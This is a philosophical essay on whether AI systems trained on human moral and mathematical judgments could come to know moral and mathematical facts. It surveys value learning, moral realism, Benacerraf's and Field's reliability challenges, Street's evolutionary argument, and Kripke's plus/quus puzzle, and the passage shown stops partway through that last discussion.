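# Can AI systems learn moral and mathematical facts from human judgments?

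## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train AI systems on records of human judgments about right and wrong and about what is true in mathematics. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what a system could learn from this training. Some think that a system that learns from good enough judges can come to know moral and mathematical facts, much as a student does. Others think it only gets better at predicting what people say. The dispute depends on older questions about what moral and mathematical facts are and how anybody gets to know them.

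Charlie Steiner put the optimistic case for morality in a forum post, *Value learning for moral essentialists*. "Value learning" is the project of having an AI system work out what matters to people from what they say and do, instead of following rules that a programmer writes down. Steiner's argument has three steps:

1. Humans have moral knowledge.
2. A learner can take knowledge from a trustworthy source. Most people know that lithium is the third element, and hardly any of them have checked.
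3. So an AI system can learn morality from humans.

Steiner wrote for moral essentialists, who would find this too quick. As the post describes them, they think that goodness is out there and that people are somehow in touch with it, roughly as they are with their own shoes. On this view, a machine that studies human opinions has no direct contact with goodness. Steiner disagrees with essentialism, and likens it to the old claim that opium makes people drowsy because it contains a sleepiness essence. But the argument is meant to work even for someone who accepts essentialism, because if people are in touch with goodness, a machine can learn about it from them at second hand, as a chemistry student learns chemistry.

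Moral progress is a problem for this. Suppose people turned against slavery because they came to see a moral fact that they had missed. A system that had memorised the rules of its day would have kept following them after people had rejected them. Steiner replies that the system should learn the intuitions and dispositions that lead people to their judgments, and that such a system, sent back to the 1700s, might become an abolitionist. This requires much more than the lithium example does, because a student can take lithium's atomic number on trust without any of a chemist's skill, while Steiner's AI needs the moral equivalent of that skill. A system that has learned from today's text has also already met the conclusion that slavery is wrong, so one that had learned only from the text of the 1700s would be a harder test.

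The argument also depends on two assumptions that need a defence. The first is that humans could have moral knowledge even if moral facts cause nothing. The second is that people are trustworthy enough as a source, even though they often get moral questions wrong.

### Three claims that often run together

Someone who feels that a machine is bound to miss the moral facts might be relying on any of three claims. The first is that moral facts are non-natural, meaning that they are neither identical with nor reducible to the facts that the natural and social sciences study, and on most accounts they cause nothing. The second is that only an immaterial mind, one that no physical process could supply, can grasp such facts. The third is that moral knowledge is innate, meaning that it is present in the learner before experience and not acquired from it. People tend to accept or reject these claims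 together, but the claims are independent, and one case for each is enough to show this.

Believing in non-natural facts doesn't require believing in a soul or in inborn knowledge of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics* lists the philosopher W. V. O. Quine among those who believe in abstract objects, things such as numbers that are outside space and time and have no effects. Quine believed in them because he thought science cannot do without them.

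An immaterial mind could learn a natural fact through the senses. Suppose people have immaterial souls, and someone touches a hot stove. The soul would then know that the stove is hot, which is a natural fact, and would have learned it through the hand.

The case for innateness comes from Fred Dretske, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Dretske imagined an animal that inherits a perfectly reliable mechanism for forming beliefs, and argued that it has knowledge even though it could never justify its beliefs. A frog, for example, could inherit such a mechanism as part of its body and use it to know facts about its pond.

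Each claim would also damage a different part of Steiner's argument. If creatures with brains can't know non-natural facts, then humans have no moral knowledge to pass on, and machines are no worse off than people. If only an immaterial mind can grasp the facts, humans may know many of them, but a machine still can't learn them. If the knowledge has to be inborn, a learner that starts without it can't acquire it by studying examples, though an engineer might be able to build it in.

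### What there might be to learn

Whether a system has learned the moral facts depends on what those facts are, if there are any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. Many realists add that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks.

Moral realists disagree about whether moral facts are natural. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that they are not, because it always makes sense to ask whether things with a given natural property, such as being pleasant, are really good. By contrast, someone who wonders whether a triangle has three sides hasn't understood the word "triangle". Naturalists reply that a person can sensibly wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is. For a naturalist, learning moral facts means learning to recognise something in the natural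 world, a bit like learning to recognise a disease. For a non-naturalist, it means forming beliefs that match non-natural facts, and how they come to match needs explaining.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but think that all of them fail to, as did claims about phlogiston (a substance that burning things were once thought to release). On this view, an AI system could learn what people believe about morality but no moral facts, even if it predicted their judgments perfectly.

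Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes, such as approval or commitment, and don't describe anything. A learner could still pick up those attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* notes that an expressivist can even say the learner has "true" moral beliefs, using "true" in a thin sense that doesn't imply the beliefs accurately describe any moral reality.

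Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever our own commitments require when someone works out their implications from a suitable point of view, such as that of a fully rational agent or an impartial spectator. If constructivists are right, human judgments are unusually good evidence about morality, because they reveal the commitments that make moral claims true. An AI system would still have to work out what those commitments require, which people may not have done themselves.

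Some of these disagreements would make no difference to a system's answers. Another forum post, *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, gives the example of a realist and an anti-realist who both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection, but disagree only about whether those ideals are the truth. Researchers can therefore study which ideals people reach through reflection without settling the metaphysics, but they can't find out that way whether those ideals count as knowledge.

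Mathematics has its own version of the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* defines platonism as the view that mathematical objects exist, are abstract, and are independent of us. Each rival view rejects at least one of these three claims. The table uses the sentence "3 is prime" as its example, which is also a running example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008).

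| View | What "3 is prime" comes to | What a learner would be learning |
|---|---|---|
| Platonism | A true description of an abstract object, the number 3 | Truths about objects that cause nothing |
| Physicalism (John Stuart Mill) | A very general truth about piles of physical things | Regularities in the physical world |
| Conceptualism (L. E. J. Brouwer) | A truth about something in the mind | Facts about mental constructions |
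| If-thenism | If there were numbers, 3 would be prime | What follows from what |
| Fictionalism (Hartry Field) | Untrue, for the same reason as "The tooth fairy is generous" | What the accepted mathematical story contains |

More recent followers of Brouwer's school replace truth with proof, so for them a system that learned mathematics would be learning what can be proved. The choice of view matters less in practice than the table might suggest. A platonist and a fictionalist could give every student the same grade on an algebra exam, while disagreeing about what a student with full marks had got right.

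### Knowledge and lucky guesses

A belief can be true and reasonable without being knowledge. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has good reason to believe it is noon, and she is right, but she doesn't know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses this example, from Bertrand Russell, to introduce two attempts to say what she lacks.

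Robert Nozick proposed one of them in 1981, the sensitivity condition: a person knows something by a given method only if, had it been false, she would not have believed it by that method. The woman fails. Had it been ten to twelve, she would still have read noon off the dial. With a working clock she would pass. (Steiner, in a comment under the post, mentions having mostly modelled the imagined essentialist on Nozick.)

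According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists now reject sensitivity, mainly because of what it implies about scepticism. A man who can see his hands passes the sensitivity test for "I have hands" but fails it for "I am not the handless victim of a demon who feeds me illusions", because such a victim would also believe he wasn't one. It seems very odd to say that the man knows he has hands but doesn't know he isn't such a victim.

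Mathematics raises a more basic problem for sensitivity, which Nozick admitted. It could not have been false that 42 × 17 = 714, so there is no point in asking what anyone would believe if it were. Sensitivity therefore can't help us assess mathematical knowledge, or knowledge of basic moral principles if, as many realists think, those could not have been false either.

The safety condition does better. A true belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given the way the person formed it. The woman at the clock has an unsafe belief, since she might easily have looked up five minutes earlier and been wrong. To cover mathematics, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard also consider other beliefs that the same method might have produced. Suppose a man tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. He ends up believing the multiplication, which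 could not have been false. But the same toss could just as easily have led him to believe the division, which is false, so his belief is true by luck and isn't knowledge.

Safety has its own difficulties. "Easily" is vague, and Williamson accepts that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can decide which other cases are similar enough to count. Juan Comesaña describes a party guest who gets correct directions but would have been sent to the wrong house if he had worn a different costume, as he nearly did. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is, although his belief could easily have been false. So safety probably works better as a test for luck than as a definition of knowledge.

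This test carries over to machines fairly well. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, describe a common practice of crediting a language model with knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, for instance by completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". But the same model may answer "Hamburg" when someone rewords the sentence, so a trivial change would have made its answer wrong. Whether models have beliefs is a separate question; Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a claim when it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. For a moral verdict, the nearby cases would include not only a rewording but also a different group of raters or a somewhat different set of training texts. A learner tracks the facts when its verdicts are right because of a dependable connection with those facts, and would stay right across changes like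 these.

### How a model learns from human judgments

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training means changing them. Human judgments enter training in three main ways.

Most of the training consists of predicting text. Developers split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. For example, if the passage is "Reading her diary was", the next word is "wrong", and the model gave "wrong" a 10 per cent chance, the adjustment raises that chance. After many adjustments, the model's probabilities come to reflect how people write about diaries, privacy and other subjects. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found, in *How Language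 Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, that organised representations of moral concerns such as harm and fairness form early in this process.

To fit a model to labels, people first label each of a set of short scenarios acceptable or unacceptable. A training program adjusts the model's weights until its answers mostly match the labels. Developers then test the model on new scenarios. The existing labels don't determine the answers to these, so the model has to generalise, and two models that fit the same labels equally well can give different answers to them.

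In the remaining method, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In a common version, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)). Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent. The language model then produces answers that no rater has seen, the reward model scores them in the raters' place, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

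In each method, the training target is something a person wrote, marked or chose. The calculation does not account for whether reading the diary was in fact wrong, so if the raters share a mistake, training rewards it.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, concludes from this that current models produce what look like moral judgments by predicting the next token in a moral sentence, cannot derive for themselves the principles they ought to follow, and so do not reason morally. This inference seems too quick. Training determines which outputs are rewarded, but not what kind of internal process produces them. Knowledge also doesn't always require derivation, as the lithium example shows. Lu's point has more force against the ambitious version of value learning, where the system has to reach a verdict that most of the people around it would have marked as wrong, as an early abolitionist did.

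## How anyone could know facts that have no causes or effects

Steiner's argument that machines could learn morality from people works only if people already know some morality. In the lithium example, chemists can know about lithium because its atoms affect their instruments. But if moral facts are non-natural and cause nothing, they have never affected an instrument or a sense organ, and it is hard to see how anyone found out about them. Numbers raise the same problem, and philosophers developed it for mathematics before they applied it to morality.

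### Benacerraf's argument

Paul Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, made two demands of any theory of mathematics. First, it should explain truth in mathematics the same way we explain truth elsewhere. The sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" seem to have the same form, so if certain cities make the first one true, certain numbers should make the second one true. (A perfect number equals the sum of the smaller numbers that divide it, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) Second, the theory should allow for an explanation of how people know mathematics, since they clearly know some.

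Benacerraf thought that almost every theory met one of these demands by sacrificing the other. Platonism treats the two sentences alike, but it makes numbers impossible to perceive. A rival approach defines mathematical truth as provability from chosen axioms, the starting assumptions of a theory. This makes knowledge easy to explain, because people can write down a proof and check it, but it doesn't explain why being provable should amount to being true.

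Matt Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, sets out the case against platonism in steps, roughly as follows:

1. A person knows a fact only if there is an appropriate causal connection between that fact and her belief.
2. If platonism is true, mathematical facts have no causal connections with anything.
3. So if platonism is true, nobody knows any mathematical facts.

Benacerraf supported the first premise with an example in which Hermione is holding a black object and knows that it is a truffle. Normally, the fact that it is a truffle helps cause her belief, perhaps through its smell. If we found out that neither she nor anyone she had heard from had ever been in contact with it, we would deny that she knew what it was. But nobody has ever been in contact with the number 28. Lutz reads the argument as a puzzle for realists like Benacerraf himself, who did not conclude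 that mathematical knowledge is impossible. Benacerraf applied the condition only to knowledge that people have to acquire, so it does not cover innate knowledge.

The second premise is hard to deny, so critics challenged the first. A cook who lights the gas under a kettle knows that the water will boil in a few minutes, but the boiling hasn't happened yet, so it can't have caused her belief. Alvin Goldman, who proposed the causal theory in 1967, allowed for such cases by accepting a common cause as a sufficient connection, and the lit gas causes both the belief and the boiling. But he had also restricted the theory to empirical knowledge, which depends on experience, and thought it unnecessary for mathematics. Lutz points out that these two repairs protect the causal theory only by taking away most of its force against mathematics and morality.

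Justin Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, notes that the theory also doesn't seem to work for general truths or for events far away in space and time. People know that copper conducts electricity, though most of the world's copper has never had any effect on them. Almost all philosophers, including Goldman, have now given up the theory.

### Field's version

Hartry Field restated Benacerraf's worry without the theory of knowledge it relied on. He grants the platonist that numbers exist, that mathematicians' beliefs about them are mostly true, and that there may be good reasons to hold those beliefs. He then asks why the beliefs match the facts so well. If someone's beliefs about a remote village in Nepal were nearly all true, although no news from the village ever reached them, we would be very reluctant to accept that there was no explanation. Field argues that if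 it seems impossible even in principle to explain how mathematicians' beliefs match the facts, that undermines belief in mathematical objects, whatever reasons we had for it. This demand for an explanation is called the reliability challenge.

Baras (2016), in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*, uses coins to show that only some improbable outcomes need explaining. If a fair coin tossed 100 times lands in a sequence with no obvious pattern, that exact sequence had a 1 in 2^100 chance, but nobody is surprised, because some sequence had to come up. If two coins land in the same such sequence, the chance of a match was also 1 in 2^100, but we would suspect that something links the coins. The platonist seems to be in the second situation. Mathematicians' beliefs agree with the facts about numbers over a very long list, and the platonist says that nothing links the beliefs to the facts.

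Field's demand is fairly modest. He doesn't ask for a finished explanation, since people were right to trust their eyes long before anyone knew how vision worked. A problem arises only when an explanation looks impossible in principle. The explanation also doesn't have to convince a sceptic. Field doesn't object when biologists explain why eyesight is reliable with theories they tested partly by looking at things.

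Lutz thinks this version is no longer about knowledge. It gives us a reason to think a theory is false because the theory leaves a striking pattern unexplained, and theories about any subject can have that fault. That seems right, but it doesn't help believers in non-natural facts much, because they still need to explain the pattern.

### Street's evolutionary argument

Moral beliefs face the same challenge, and evolution strengthens it. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. In most times and places, people have thought that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has treated them well deserves the same in return. Creatures that instead attacked their young and punished their helpers would have left few descendants.

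Street thinks natural selection influenced people's considered moral judgments mostly indirectly. It shaped simple tendencies like those chimpanzees seem to have, such as feeling drawn to help those who help them, and these tendencies then shaped the judgments. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might have felt that killing another man's children was sometimes called for, and human morality would look very different. Street admits that the details are speculative and makes the argument conditional on the outline being right.

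A realist must say whether these evolutionary pressures had anything to do with the moral truth. If they didn't, letting them shape our moral beliefs was like setting out for Bermuda and drifting wherever the wind and tides took the boat. We could have ended up with mostly true beliefs only by an extraordinary fluke, so most of our moral beliefs are probably false.

A realist may answer that people have since corrected their moral judgments by reasoning. Street replies that people can assess their moral judgments only by relying on other moral judgments. In this method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person compares her judgments about cases with general principles and adjusts both until they fit. If her initial judgments were badly mistaken, so were the ones she used to correct them.

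Suppose instead that the pressures did have something to do with the truth, because ancestors who could grasp moral truths did better. Street points out that this is a scientific hypothesis, which has to compete with other explanations. On a rival account, moral judgments helped our ancestors by getting them to behave in useful ways, whether or not the judgments were true, much as a reflex helps by pulling a hand away from a hot surface. Street argues that this account is simpler and clearer, and that it explains more of the pattern in what people value.

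We can't explain why it was useful to believe there was a cliff ahead without mentioning the cliff. But to explain why it was useful to believe that parents should look after their children, we only have to mention that children whose parents look after them tend to survive.

For Street, this is a reason to give up realism and hold that truths about value depend on our attitudes. On that view, evolution doesn't undermine our value judgments, because it helped produce the attitudes that make them true. Realists who think moral facts are natural facts can instead reply that such facts can cause beliefs, though Street thinks some of these realists face the dilemma too.

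### Harman's contrast

Gilbert Harman drew a related contrast in 1977. Physicists rely on mathematics to explain what they observe, but nobody seems to need moral principles to explain an observation. If a bystander sees a beating and judges it wrong, a psychologist can explain her judgment by what she saw and how her parents raised her, without adding that the beating really was wrong. Some philosophers, including Richard Joyce, conclude that evolution undermines moral beliefs but not beliefs about simple arithmetic, because no one can explain why people believe that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that it is true.

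Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, argues that this argument confuses the question of what reason we have to hold a belief with the question of why our beliefs match the facts. The fact that physics needs numbers may be a reason to believe in them, but it doesn't explain how human brains came to have true beliefs about them. An astronomer can use a mathematical function to predict the moon's orbit, but the function doesn't act on the moon or on the astronomer's brain. So Harman's contrast, even if it is genuine, doesn't answer Field's challenge for mathematics. It also covers only as much mathematics as science needs, which probably leaves out higher set theory.

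### Enoch's third factor

David Enoch, a non-naturalist realist, called the reliability challenge the strongest version of the epistemological objection to his view, and tried to answer it in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Two things can be correlated without either causing the other if a third thing explains both. Suppose an act is wrong because it causes pointless pain. The pain also causes screams, then pity, and eventually the belief that the act is wrong. The belief and the moral fact would then be correlated even though the moral fact caused nothing. Enoch's own version starts from the premise that survival is good. Selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive, so if survival is good, those beliefs tend to be right.

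This explanation works better for morality than for mathematics. Pain might make an act wrong, but nothing in the natural world makes 28 a perfect number, so it is hard to find anything that could explain both the mathematical fact and people's belief in it.

The obvious objection to Enoch's explanation is that it assumes a moral claim. Street and Allan Gibbard think such explanations amount to the claim that our moral judgments are true and that evolution happened to lead us to them. Street's lions help show the problem. A lion philosopher could say that killing a rival's cubs is good, that selection led lions to think so, and that lions are therefore reliable about morality. This explanation has the same structure as Enoch's, so no one can tell from the structure which of them is right.

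But it is hard to say what rule Enoch has broken. Dogramaci (2016), in *Explaining Our Moral Reliability*, looks for a rule that would exclude explanations like Enoch's. The most promising candidate forbids using a method to supply premises that already entail most of what the method leads us to believe. "A life-affirming morality is mostly true" is such a premise. Dogramaci then argues that if a standard prevents us from explaining why our moral beliefs are reliable, it also prevents us from explaining why induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones) is reliable, and it would be absurd to give up induction. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by arguing that, whether a certain normative claim is true or false, one side of Street's dilemma is tenable.

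Enoch's reply seems good enough for Field's question, because Field granted that the beliefs were true. But it doesn't help someone find out whether they are true.

### Necessary truths and stable beliefs

Clarke-Doane offers a reply meant to cover both morality and mathematics, and starts by asking what "explaining the reliability" of a belief must involve if being unable to explain it is a reason to drop the belief.

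Field often suggests that the trouble is a lack of sensitivity, meaning that we would have had the same mathematical beliefs even if the mathematical facts had been different. But, as Nozick admitted, this test doesn't help with truths that could not have been false. On the standard account, "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in all the possible situations most like ours in which A holds. If A is "28 is not a perfect number", A holds in no possible situation. The conditional is then true because it has no counterexample, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true of a room without unicorns. So any belief in a necessary truth passes the test, however someone formed it.

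Field answers that we can talk sensibly about impossible situations, and that mathematicians do so when they discuss what would follow if some axiom were false. Clarke-Doane replies that if we allow this, too many other beliefs fail the test. Some metaphysicians hold that there are no cars, only atoms arranged in the shape of cars. If they were right, the rest of us would still believe in cars. If this insensitivity to the truth undermines belief in arithmetic, it also undermines belief in cars.

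Clarke-Doane thinks it is more reasonable to demand that our beliefs be safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false. A true belief is unsafe if either the facts or the belief could easily have been different while the other stayed the same. Basic mathematical and moral truths, if they are necessary, could not have been different. Street's own argument suggests that our core moral beliefs could not easily have been different either, since creatures who thought it good to kill their offspring would have died out. A necessary truth has probability 1, so if the chance that humans would come to believe it was 0.99, the chance that they would believe it and be right was also 0.99. A good evolutionary explanation of a moral belief may therefore make the belief more secure.

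Clarke-Doane turns this into a general principle called Modal Security: information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us a reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. He considers a machine that sorts sentences of logic into valid and invalid but was stuck on "valid" for its last five answers. Those answers may be right, and the machine couldn't easily have given others, but learning that it was stuck seems to destroy our reason to trust them. Clarke-Doane says this is because the machine could easily have been given an invalid sentence and would have labeled it valid too.

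An astrologer could use the same defence if astrological truths would be necessary and nobody could easily have believed otherwise. Clarke-Doane accepts this and replies that the mistake was to grant that the astrologer's beliefs were true and justified. That is a fair answer, but it means that the defence does nothing to show that our own moral beliefs are true.

The defence also covers only beliefs that are stable. Darwin thought that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Whether that could easily have happened is an empirical question, and we probably could not easily have lacked the belief that one should not kill one's children. But societies with the same evolutionary past have disagreed about slavery and still disagree about how to treat animals. Clarke-Doane allows that a cultural history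 of our moral beliefs could show that we might easily have had different ones, in which case those beliefs would not be safe.

Lutz doesn't think that safety and sensitivity are enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, a stage hypnotist picks a claim at random, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen, and makes Connie believe it whenever she hears a bell. The bell can produce only this belief, and the belief could not have been false, so it is both safe and sensitive, but Connie is right by luck. Lutz concludes that direct knowledge of a fact (knowledge not inferred from something else) requires the fact to help explain the experiences or intuitions on which the belief rests. As Lutz defines them, non-natural facts can't explain any experience, so nobody could know them directly. His requirement is close to Benacerraf's original condition, with explanation in place of causation.

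Connie's case is not decisive. The hypnotist could easily have chosen a false claim, just as the stuck machine could easily have been given an invalid sentence. If we count the hypnotist's choice as part of how Connie came to her belief, the belief is unsafe. Lutz answers that how someone acquired a method is separate from what the method delivers. For a trained AI system, though, it seems natural to count both, because someone deciding whether to trust its verdicts wants to know whether the training could easily have produced different ones.

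### Pluralism

Full-blooded platonism, which Mark Balaguer defends in *A Platonist Epistemology*, is a more radical way to make mathematical beliefs safe. On this view, every mathematical object that could exist does exist, so any consistent mathematical theory is true of some objects. Similarly, if every possible village existed, the person with the beliefs about Nepal would be right about some village as long as their beliefs were consistent. Field agrees that a view like this would explain how mathematicians come to have true beliefs.

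Geometry is the most familiar case. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that through any point not on a line there is exactly one parallel to that line. This is false in other geometries, which are just as consistent, and few people now think that only one geometry can be true as pure mathematics. Pluralists say the same about sets and numbers. If they are right, some questions that seem to have one answer, such as whether a disputed axiom of set theory is true, don't have one. Mathematicians would also still need a way to tell which theories are consistent, and pluralism doesn't provide one.

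Clarke-Doane's later book *Morality and Mathematics* argues that this treatment doesn't work for morality, and Sharon Berry describes the reasoning in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*. Suppose someone can save five people by killing one. A moral pluralist might tell her that the killing is good in one sense and bad in another, just as a line has one parallel through a given point in Euclid's geometry and several in other geometries. She still has to decide whether to kill. On Clarke-Doane's view, even if she knew that she ought to kill the one, she could still wonder whether to do what she ought or what she "ought*", where "ought*" belongs to a rival moral system.

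Berry doubts that this question is open, because someone who sincerely accepts that she ought to do something already intends to do it, unless her will is weak. If she hears about the rival system and hesitates, she is reconsidering what she ought to do. Berry also sees no reason why choosing should commit anyone to thinking that the choice matches some special fact, and without that commitment there is no match to explain. If Berry is right, pluralism about morality might work after all. But a traditional moral realist won't want it, because the lions' morality could then be as true in its own terms as ours is in ours.

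### Whether morality is worse off than mathematics

Many people would accept that there is mathematical knowledge, however puzzling, but doubt that there is moral knowledge. They often cite proof as the difference, as the philosopher James Rachels did. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology: The Mathematics Analogy*, answers that a proof shows only that a result follows from certain axioms, and anyone could choose moral axioms and prove results from them in the same sense. The important question is how mathematicians know that their axioms are true.

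The traditional answer is that the axioms are self-evident, but Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1907 that axioms are often more doubtful than the theorems they imply. Clarke-Doane's example is set theory's axiom of Replacement, which is roughly that if we replace each member of a set with something else according to a definite rule, the results also form a set. This is far from obvious, and it implies that there are enormous infinite numbers. It is plausible mainly because it also implies things that already seemed right, such as that we can count past all the whole numbers and then do the same again. So mathematicians seem to justify axioms by reflective equilibrium, the method that Street described for ethics. They look for principles that fit the results they trust, and sometimes give up a result to keep a good principle.

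Experts also dispute the axioms of mathematics. Hermann Weyl rejected the principle that every collection of real numbers with an upper bound has a lowest upper bound, on which calculus rests. George Boolos thought it reasonable to doubt that every set has a set of all its subsets. Edward Nelson rejected the claim that every natural number has a successor. All three accepted that 1 + 1 = 2, but some moral claims are also almost universally accepted, such as that it is wrong to burn babies for fun. Most mathematicians have no firm view about which axioms are true, and Clarke-Doane sees notorious disagreement among those who do. This disagreement is also harder to explain away than moral disagreement, because an axiom of set theory seldom affects people's religion or personal interests.

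This comparison is convincing for foundational questions but less so for everyday ones. Two mathematicians who disagree about the axiom of Replacement will still agree about almost every proof they read, whereas people who disagree about basic moral principles often disagree about everyday decisions too.

Clarke-Doane also argues that Field's challenge may be weaker against morality than against mathematics. "2 is prime" is about a number, which has no effects, whereas "Osama bin Laden was wicked" is about a man who affected many people, so at most the property of wickedness causes nothing. The property of being a restaurant may also cause nothing, since the cooks, tables and payments seem to produce all the effects, yet nobody finds it mysterious that people know about restaurants. A place can't stop being a restaurant unless what people do there changes, and people notice those changes.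 Similarly, two cases can't differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect, a principle philosophers call supervenience.

Moral facts still differ from facts about restaurants. Someone who knew all about the cooking and the payments but denied that the place was a restaurant would have misunderstood the word, whereas someone can fully understand "wrong", know every natural fact about an act, and still deny that it is wrong. Clarke-Doane replies that some metaphysicians think there are no restaurants, only particles arranged in certain ways, and that they understand the word too. This doesn't seem to settle the matter, because those metaphysicians can still pick out the places that everyone else calls restaurants, but two people who agree on all the natural facts about abortion may still classify it differently.

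### From the facts to a trained model

An AI system that learns from human judgments stands at the end of a chain, and each link raises its own question.

| Link | What connects the two ends | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the fact to human belief | Disputed, if the fact causes nothing | Beliefs may match the facts only by luck, or not at all |
| From human belief to training data | People write, label scenarios and choose between answers | They lie, joke, hurry, or share a mistake |
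| From training data to the model | Training adjusts the weights | The model generalises in the wrong way |

The last two links are ordinary causal processes that researchers can study by experiment. They may fail, but they aren't mysterious in Benacerraf's sense. If there is a mystery, it is in the first link, which exists before anyone builds a machine.

A child who learns from her parents that cruelty is wrong is at the end of a similar chain. If moral facts cause nothing, a lack of causal contact would rule out her knowledge as well as the machine's. One might object that she will later think about cruelty and see for herself that it is wrong, while the machine only repeats what people told it. But the wrongness of cruelty wouldn't cause her to see it either.

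One reply is that people have a special faculty for grasping such facts. Kurt Gödel thought people have something like a perception of sets, because we feel compelled to accept the axioms of set theory as true. Benacerraf objected that this explains little without an account of how the faculty connects us with sets. Anyone who claims that only humans have this faculty must also explain why a machine couldn't have it.

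The replies to Field mostly apply to machines too, though some apply better than others. If pain makes acts wrong and also causes people to believe they are wrong, then it also helps cause what people write, and so what a model learns. If every consistent mathematical theory is true, then any consistent theory a machine accepts is true. And if Lutz is right that nobody can know non-natural facts directly, there are no experts on them for a machine to learn from.

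A machine may do worse than a person on safety. A mother would probably love her children whatever books she had read, but a model's moral verdicts depend on its training texts and raters, and developers could easily have chosen others. The choice may matter little for beliefs that appear in almost any large collection of human writing, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, but it could matter a lot for contested questions. This weakness lies in the later links, and developers can measure it by training on different data and comparing the verdicts.

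### From calculus to morality

A forum post, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, goes further and argues that a sufficiently capable AI would work out the moral facts for itself. The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI might want only to make paperclips. The post questions this by arguing that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and would know that there can't be married bachelors. If it can figure out non-natural facts like these, the post argues, it can figure out non-natural moral facts too.

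This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine can't know a fact simply because the fact is non-natural. If a machine can know that 28 is a perfect number, and that is a fact about an abstract object, then the machine can know some non-natural facts. But these conditions may not both hold, because an AI could be excellent at calculus and know only what follows from the axioms.

But an AI that can learn one kind of non-natural fact can't necessarily learn another. An AI that gets its calculus wrong will build rockets that miss, so its own goals give it a reason to correct the mistake, but an AI that is wrong about the value of paperclips will make just as many of them. Harman's contrast matters here, even though it doesn't answer Field, because failed predictions can expose errors in the mathematics a learner uses, while nothing comparable seems to expose errors in its basic values. Pluralism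 wouldn't help either. If the AI's calculus is true because every consistent theory is true, then a consistent morality that values paperclips might be true for the same reason, and it wouldn't give the AI a reason to stop making them. The post's argument also requires a further step, that the AI act on the moral facts once it knows them.

One commenter on the post points out that two lines parallel to a third must be parallel to each other only in Euclid's geometry, even though the rule seems obvious. The commenter argues that an intelligent being that started from different moral axioms could similarly arrive at a coherent morality that goes against most of what humans consider good. This is a serious objection to the idea that an AI would discover morality by intelligence alone. It is a weaker objection to Steiner's proposal, because there the AI takes its starting points from people and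 doesn't have to choose among all the coherent ones.

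## Whether knowing abstract truths requires an immaterial mind

If facts about numbers cause nothing, people have no more causal contact with them than computers have. Some philosophers conclude that people must reach these facts through a non-physical part of the mind that computers lack. Their arguments are mostly about logic and mathematics, but someone who thinks moral facts are non-natural could apply the same arguments to morality. They would then expect a machine trained on human judgments to miss moral facts, however good the judgments were.

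### Plus and quus

James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued that some thinking cannot be wholly physical. Edward Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument and gives its structure in three lines:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking is the kind people do in mathematics and logic. A thought is determinate if there is a fact about exactly what it means, or exactly which rule the thinker is following. This sense of "determinate" is unrelated to determinism or free will.

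The second premise relies on an example Saul Kripke published in 1982. Suppose Anna has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus". Quus gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
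| 30 and 41 | 71 | 71 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

If Anna meant quus, 5 is the answer that fits her past use of the word. Every sum she has done fits both functions. If she says she remembers following the instruction to count the two groups together, the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count", since that word could also have a deviant meaning that differs from the usual one only once the numbers reach 57. If she has already added numbers that large, the sceptic can choose a number larger than any she has used.

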